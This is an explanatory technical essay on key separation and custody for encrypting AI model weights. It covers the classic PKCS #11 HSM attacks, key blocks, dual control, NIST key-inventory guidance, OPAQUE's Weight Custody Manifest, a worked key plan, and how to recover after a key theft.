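Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed how an attacker who can send commands to an HSM can get around its attributes. Suppose an intruder takes over an account on the developer's HSM, which holds a model secret S marked as sensitive but extractable:

1. The intruder creates a new key K that may both wrap keys and decrypt data.
2. The intruder asks the HSM to wrap S with K, and receives T = E(K, S).
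3. The intruder asks the HSM to decrypt T with K as though it were ordinary data, and receives D(K, E(K, S)) = S.

The HSM reveals the secret even though it has enforced every attribute. It cannot detect that T contains a key, because a wrapped key looks like any other ciphertext.

Banning keys with both attributes isn't enough. PKCS #11 allowed programs to change many attributes later, so the intruder could wrap S, switch K from wrapping to decrypting, and then decrypt T. Even if K's attributes were permanent, the intruder could export K in wrapped form and import it twice, once as a wrapping key and once as a decryption key, because the wrapped copy contained no record of what K was for.

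Clulow also found that an HSM would wrap any extractable key with any public key, including one an intruder had just made. The developer's key broker does something similar on purpose when it encrypts file keys with a server's public key. The file keys have to be extractable because the server needs them, so attestation has to show that the public key belongs to a machine that is allowed to receive them.

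Some of the attacks worked even on unextractable keys. One PKCS #11 command creates a new key by taking the exclusive or of an existing key and a known pattern. An attacker could use it to make 65,536 variants of a secret key, encrypt the same block with each and store the results. The attacker could then try random keys until one gave a stored result, which would reveal the original key. For the 56-bit DES keys of the time, this took about 2³⁹ attempts, which about $1,000 of equipment could make in 22 hours. A 256-bit AES key would take about 2²³⁹ attempts, so the attack doesn't threaten the developer's keys, but it shows why an HSM should offer as few commands as possible.

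These problems affected security tokens as well as the standard's text. Centenaro and Focardi's *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification* describes the state of PKCS #11 tokens as "rather poor".

### Attaching the purpose to the key

The general fix is to give each key a permanent purpose, refuse conflicting combinations, and keep the purpose attached when the key leaves the device. A key block keeps the purpose attached by combining a header that states the key's permitted use, the encrypted key, and a MAC that covers both. If someone changes the header from "wrap keys" to "decrypt data", the MAC no longer matches and the receiving HSM rejects the key. Clulow pointed to a key-block format that a group of payment-technology companies had proposed in 2002.

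The developer can get the same protection from AES-GCM by authenticating the header along with the wrapped model secret. The header might give the purpose as "derive file keys" and name the model, version and cloud provider. This protection works only if every device that can unwrap the secret also obeys the header.

PKCS #11 has since gained some of these protections. OASIS, which maintains the standard, lists an attribute in *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2* that lets only trusted keys wrap a given key. Another sets the attributes of anything a given wrapping key unwraps. According to the note, unwrapping can still create a duplicate of a key with different attributes. *How to wrap it up* (Dax, Künnemann and colleagues, 2019) proposes using authenticated encryption to protect a key's permissions during export and import, and formally verifies the design.

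An HSM can also use a KDF to remove the conflict. If it derives one key from K with the label "wrap" and another with the label "data", the intruder's last step decrypts T with the wrong key and produces random bits.

### Who can change the rules?

Technical limits don't help if one administrator can remove them. In PKCS #11, a security officer manages users but can't perform cryptographic operations. Clulow noted that a dishonest officer could create a new user with a known PIN and log in as that user. The standard did not directly require dual control, in which two people must act together.

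Cloud services have a similar weakness. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers give some people permission to manage keys and others permission to use them. But whoever creates a key also writes its policy, so they can grant themselves both permissions. AWS's *Best practices for IAM policies* therefore advises customers to limit who may create keys.

A policy can also restrict a key to particular software. According to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a customer can restrict a key to enclaves (Amazon's TEEs) that one developer has signed. The policy then doesn't need to change after each update, but an old enclave with a known flaw may carry the same developer's signature, so the developer should also check the enclave's measurement before releasing file keys.

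The developer in the running example could divide the work among three teams. The release team would sign weight lists, the infrastructure team would run the key-management service, and the security team would keep the log. Changing the release policy would need approval from two of the teams. To back up the key-wrapping key, the developer could use secret sharing to split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it. The developer could then recover the key even after losing two parts, and a thief would need to steal three.

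The developer also needs to know which keys it has. Part 2 of NIST's key-management guide (Barker and Barker, 2019) requires federal agencies to keep an inventory of every long-term key. Each entry must include the key's type, algorithm, owner, application, location and status, and identify any other keys used to generate or distribute it. After a theft, the developer can follow these links to find other keys the thief may be able to reach.

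They also require agencies to log the generation, distribution, storage, use and destruction of keys. Usage records can reveal a breach of the one-purpose rule that the HSM failed to stop. For example, if the weight-signing key signed three messages on a day when the release team published only one list, someone should investigate the other two.

Finally, the developer should test that its systems refuse forbidden requests:

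- The logging system asks the HSM to sign an entry with the weight-signing key.
- An administrator asks the HSM to decrypt a wrapped model secret as ordinary data.
- Someone imports a wrapped model secret after changing the purpose in its header.
- A server receives a list of file hashes signed with the log-signing key.
- The key broker receives an attestation token signed with its own TLS key.

All five requests should fail, and the matching permitted requests should succeed, which rules out a broken system that refuses everything. A similar test of Microsoft's email software, using a token signed with a consumer key, would have exposed its missing check. The developer should repeat the tests after every software update.

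### What does AI-security guidance say?

Guidance for AI developers tends to cover who may see a key in more detail than what each key may do. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the server operator must not see model keys, unencrypted weights or decrypted memory. The confidential-computing software supplier must not see production model keys either, unless it explicitly runs a trusted key-release service. The document also states that the model provider should have no access to the customer's data stores or infrastructure administration.

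In NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the software image has no interactive administrator access by default, and any "break-glass" (emergency) access needs separate approval. Without that approval requirement, staff could use emergency access to bypass every limit on the keys.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but a developer could follow that recommendation while using one key for everything. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, strongly recommends that model producers sign claims about their models. Developers would then have more kinds of statements to sign, and so more need for labels or separate keys.

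FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial services, lists the use of one key for several cryptographic purposes as a threat in its catalogue for cloud key management. FINOS says one operation could act as an oracle for the other. This is how an attacker can make an RSA signing service decrypt messages. The catalogue covers cloud services in general, but an AI developer could use it to check its own key service.

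These documents describe recommended designs, so they are weak evidence of what AI companies do in practice. For example, the confidential-inference guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles but does not list Anthropic's keys.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The confidential-computing company OPAQUE has released a proposed standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for enforcing release conditions on model weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that it is for AI companies whose customers want to run models on their own infrastructure. The model's builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. The builder can also withdraw access later.

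The exchange resembles the key release in the running example, although whether the GPU must attest as well as the CPU depends on the builder's conditions. The standard also separates the transport key, which protects the delivery, from the key that decrypts the weights.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 test cases pass, but the test suite also uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. A developer that adopted the standard would have to test those checks on its own hardware.

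OPAQUE also says two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds help users confirm they have the published code, but they don't show that the code is secure.

OPAQUE acknowledges that the standard can't detect an attestation forged with a key extracted from a chip. This weakness is especially serious because the standard is meant to protect a model from the customer, who may have the servers in their own building. Withdrawing access can stop future key releases, but it can't recover weights the customer has already extracted. The standard is a useful common format for release conditions, but it should be combined with a list of approved chips and some independent control over the premises.

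### A key plan for the trillion-parameter model

The plan below assumes that the key-management service runs on the developer's own machines, the rented servers have AMD CPUs, and the B200s handle keys as H100s do. Each server runs one CVM. "Model secret" means the random secret used to derive the 400 file keys.

| Key | Sole purpose | Holder | Place of storage | Generated or derived | Lifetime | Effect of compromise |
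|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-wrapping key | Wrap model secrets | Key-management service | Developer's HSM | Generated | 2 years | Exposes every model secret it wrapped |
| Model secret | Derive file keys for one version at one provider | Key-management service | Wrapped, in ordinary storage | Generated | 1 year | Exposes all 2 TB, given the ciphertext |
| Weight-encryption keys (400) | Encrypt one file each | Key-management service; 200 go to each CVM | Memory only | Derived from the model secret | Same as the model secret | Exposes 5 GB per key, given the ciphertext |
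| Weight-signing key | Sign lists of file hashes | Release team | Release team's HSM | Generated | 1 year | Altered weights pass as genuine |
| Broker's TLS key | Prove the broker's identity | Key broker | Broker's HSM | Generated | 1 year | A false broker can answer servers |
| Token-signing key | Sign attestation results | Attestation service | Attestation service's HSM | Generated | 90 days | Unapproved machines can get file keys |
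| Delivery key pairs (2) | Receive file keys | One CVM each | CVM memory | Generated | Until restart | Exposes file keys sent to that server |
| Request key pair | Decrypt users' requests | Both CVMs | CVM memory | Generated | 1 day | Exposes recorded requests |
| Chip secrets | Derive a chip's keys | Each CPU and GPU | Chip | Set at manufacture | Life of the chip | Exposes the keys derived from them |
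| Device identity keys (16) | Certify attestation keys | One GPU each | GPU fuses | Set at manufacture | Life of the GPU | False attestation keys for that GPU |
| Attestation keys | Sign hardware reports | Each CPU and GPU | Security processor | Derived from a chip secret | Until the measured firmware or its version changes | False reports for that chip |
| Session keys (704 or more) | Protect one connection | The devices at each end | Device memory | Derived from a shared secret | One session | Exposes traffic on that connection |
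| Log-signing key | Sign the key-release log | Log service | Separate log machine | Generated | 1 day | Recent entries can be rewritten |
| Receipt keys (2) | Sign receipts for file keys | One CVM each | CVM memory | Generated | Until restart | False receipts from that server |

The one-year limit on the model secret follows NIST's suggestion for key-derivation keys. The CVMs never request a sealing key from the CPU, so the CPU's attestation key only signs reports.

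The plan includes more than 1,100 keys, since the sixteen GPUs need 704 session keys and the weight files need another 400. The developer has to keep only six of them in long-term storage or on the log machine. Chipmakers have already built some of the rest into the hardware, and the hardware and software create the others as needed.

### What must be replaced after a theft?

Suppose an intruder breaks into the log machine at 3:20 p.m. on Thursday and copies that day's log-signing key, and the developer finds out on Saturday. The developer has to replace only the log-signing key. It should send auditors the new public key by a separate route, because the intruder could have used Thursday's key to approve a false key for Friday. The independent timestamp from 3 p.m. still protects entries made before then. The security team has to compare later entries with the servers' receipts and any copies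 auditors already have.

If a faulty backup leaks the weight key for file 12, the developer can derive a new key with the label "file 12, revision 2" and re-encrypt that file. Reading and writing its 5 GB at 1 GB per second would take about ten seconds. The developer should then delete every copy of the old ciphertext. If the backup leaked the model secret instead, the developer would need a new secret and would have to re-encrypt all 2 TB, which would take a little over an hour.

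The developer can keep the key-wrapping key, the signing keys and the log key. The signed list of hashes also remains valid, because it covers the unencrypted weights. Replacing the key doesn't help if the thief has already copied the ciphertext. If the thief got the key with a forged attestation, the developer has to block that method first, or the thief can get the new key the same way.

Someone who extracts the chip secret from a CPU in server 1 can compute that CPU's attestation keys for every firmware version, so updating the firmware won't help. The provider has to replace the CPU, and the developer has to remove the old chip from its approved list and ask AMD to revoke the chip's certificates. The other chips can keep their keys, because their secrets are unrelated.

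The chip secret doesn't let the thief decrypt earlier key releases, since each CVM generated its delivery key pair independently. But someone who could open the server may also have read its memory. The developer should therefore check the log for unexplained releases and, even if it finds none, generate a new model secret and re-encrypt the weights.

NIST's draft requires organisations to document a recovery plan in advance. Barker and Barker say the plan should identify whom to notify, who will carry out the recovery and how to get new keys, and include an inventory of all keys. They call an undetected theft the worst kind, and a recovery plan only helps once someone has noticed the theft.

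### What does separation cost?

Extra keys take up very little storage but are more work to manage. Each separately managed key needs an owner, a backup, access rules and a replacement date, and staff can get any of these wrong. If the broker's TLS certificate expires unnoticed, a restarted server can't get its file keys and the model stays offline. If the developer loses the key-wrapping key and its backup, it can't unwrap the model secret. It could still re-encrypt its original weights, but only after an outage.

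Frequent manual key changes add to the risk. Barker and Barker warn that short key lifetimes can be counterproductive when avoiding an outage matters most and the process for changing keys is prone to error.

Suppose each manual key change has a 1% chance of a serious mistake. The plan has seven or eight manual changes a year, since the log key changes automatically, which gives about a 7% chance of at least one mistake. Changing the same five keys every month would mean 60 changes a year and a 45% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, but the developer should probably automate a key change before making it more frequent.

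Some keys don't need long-term storage. According to NVIDIA, OpenSSF's model-signing format supports "keyless" signing through a service called Sigstore. The signer still creates a key, but uses it for one signature and then discards it. When the signer logs in, Sigstore gives the key a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The release team has no private key to back up, but it must protect the login account, and anyone checking the signature has to trust Sigstore.

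### Derived keys or independent keys?

Deriving keys with labels is better than generating independent keys when the same system holds all the keys, they protect the same thing and they expire together. The 400 file keys meet all three conditions. Independent file keys would give the developer 400 secrets to back up, and one faulty backup could stop the model from loading. They would add little protection, because the key-management service would hold all of them. If the service wrapped them all with one key-wrapping key, a thief who stole that key could still unwrap every one.

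Independent keys are worth the extra work when one key has to stay secure even if another is stolen. If the developer derived its log-signing key from the model secret, someone who stole the secret could take the weights and then forge the record of the theft. The two keys also have different holders and lifetimes, so a shared secret would have to be available to both the log service and the key-management service.

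Independent keys are also better when the developer may have to destroy one without affecting the others. Suppose 100 customers each have their own fine-tuned version of the model, and one leaves and asks the developer to delete its version. If that version has an independent secret, the developer can destroy every copy of the secret, and any forgotten backup of the encrypted weights becomes unreadable. If all 100 secrets came from one master secret, the developer could recompute the departed customer's keys for as long as it kept the master secret for the other 99.
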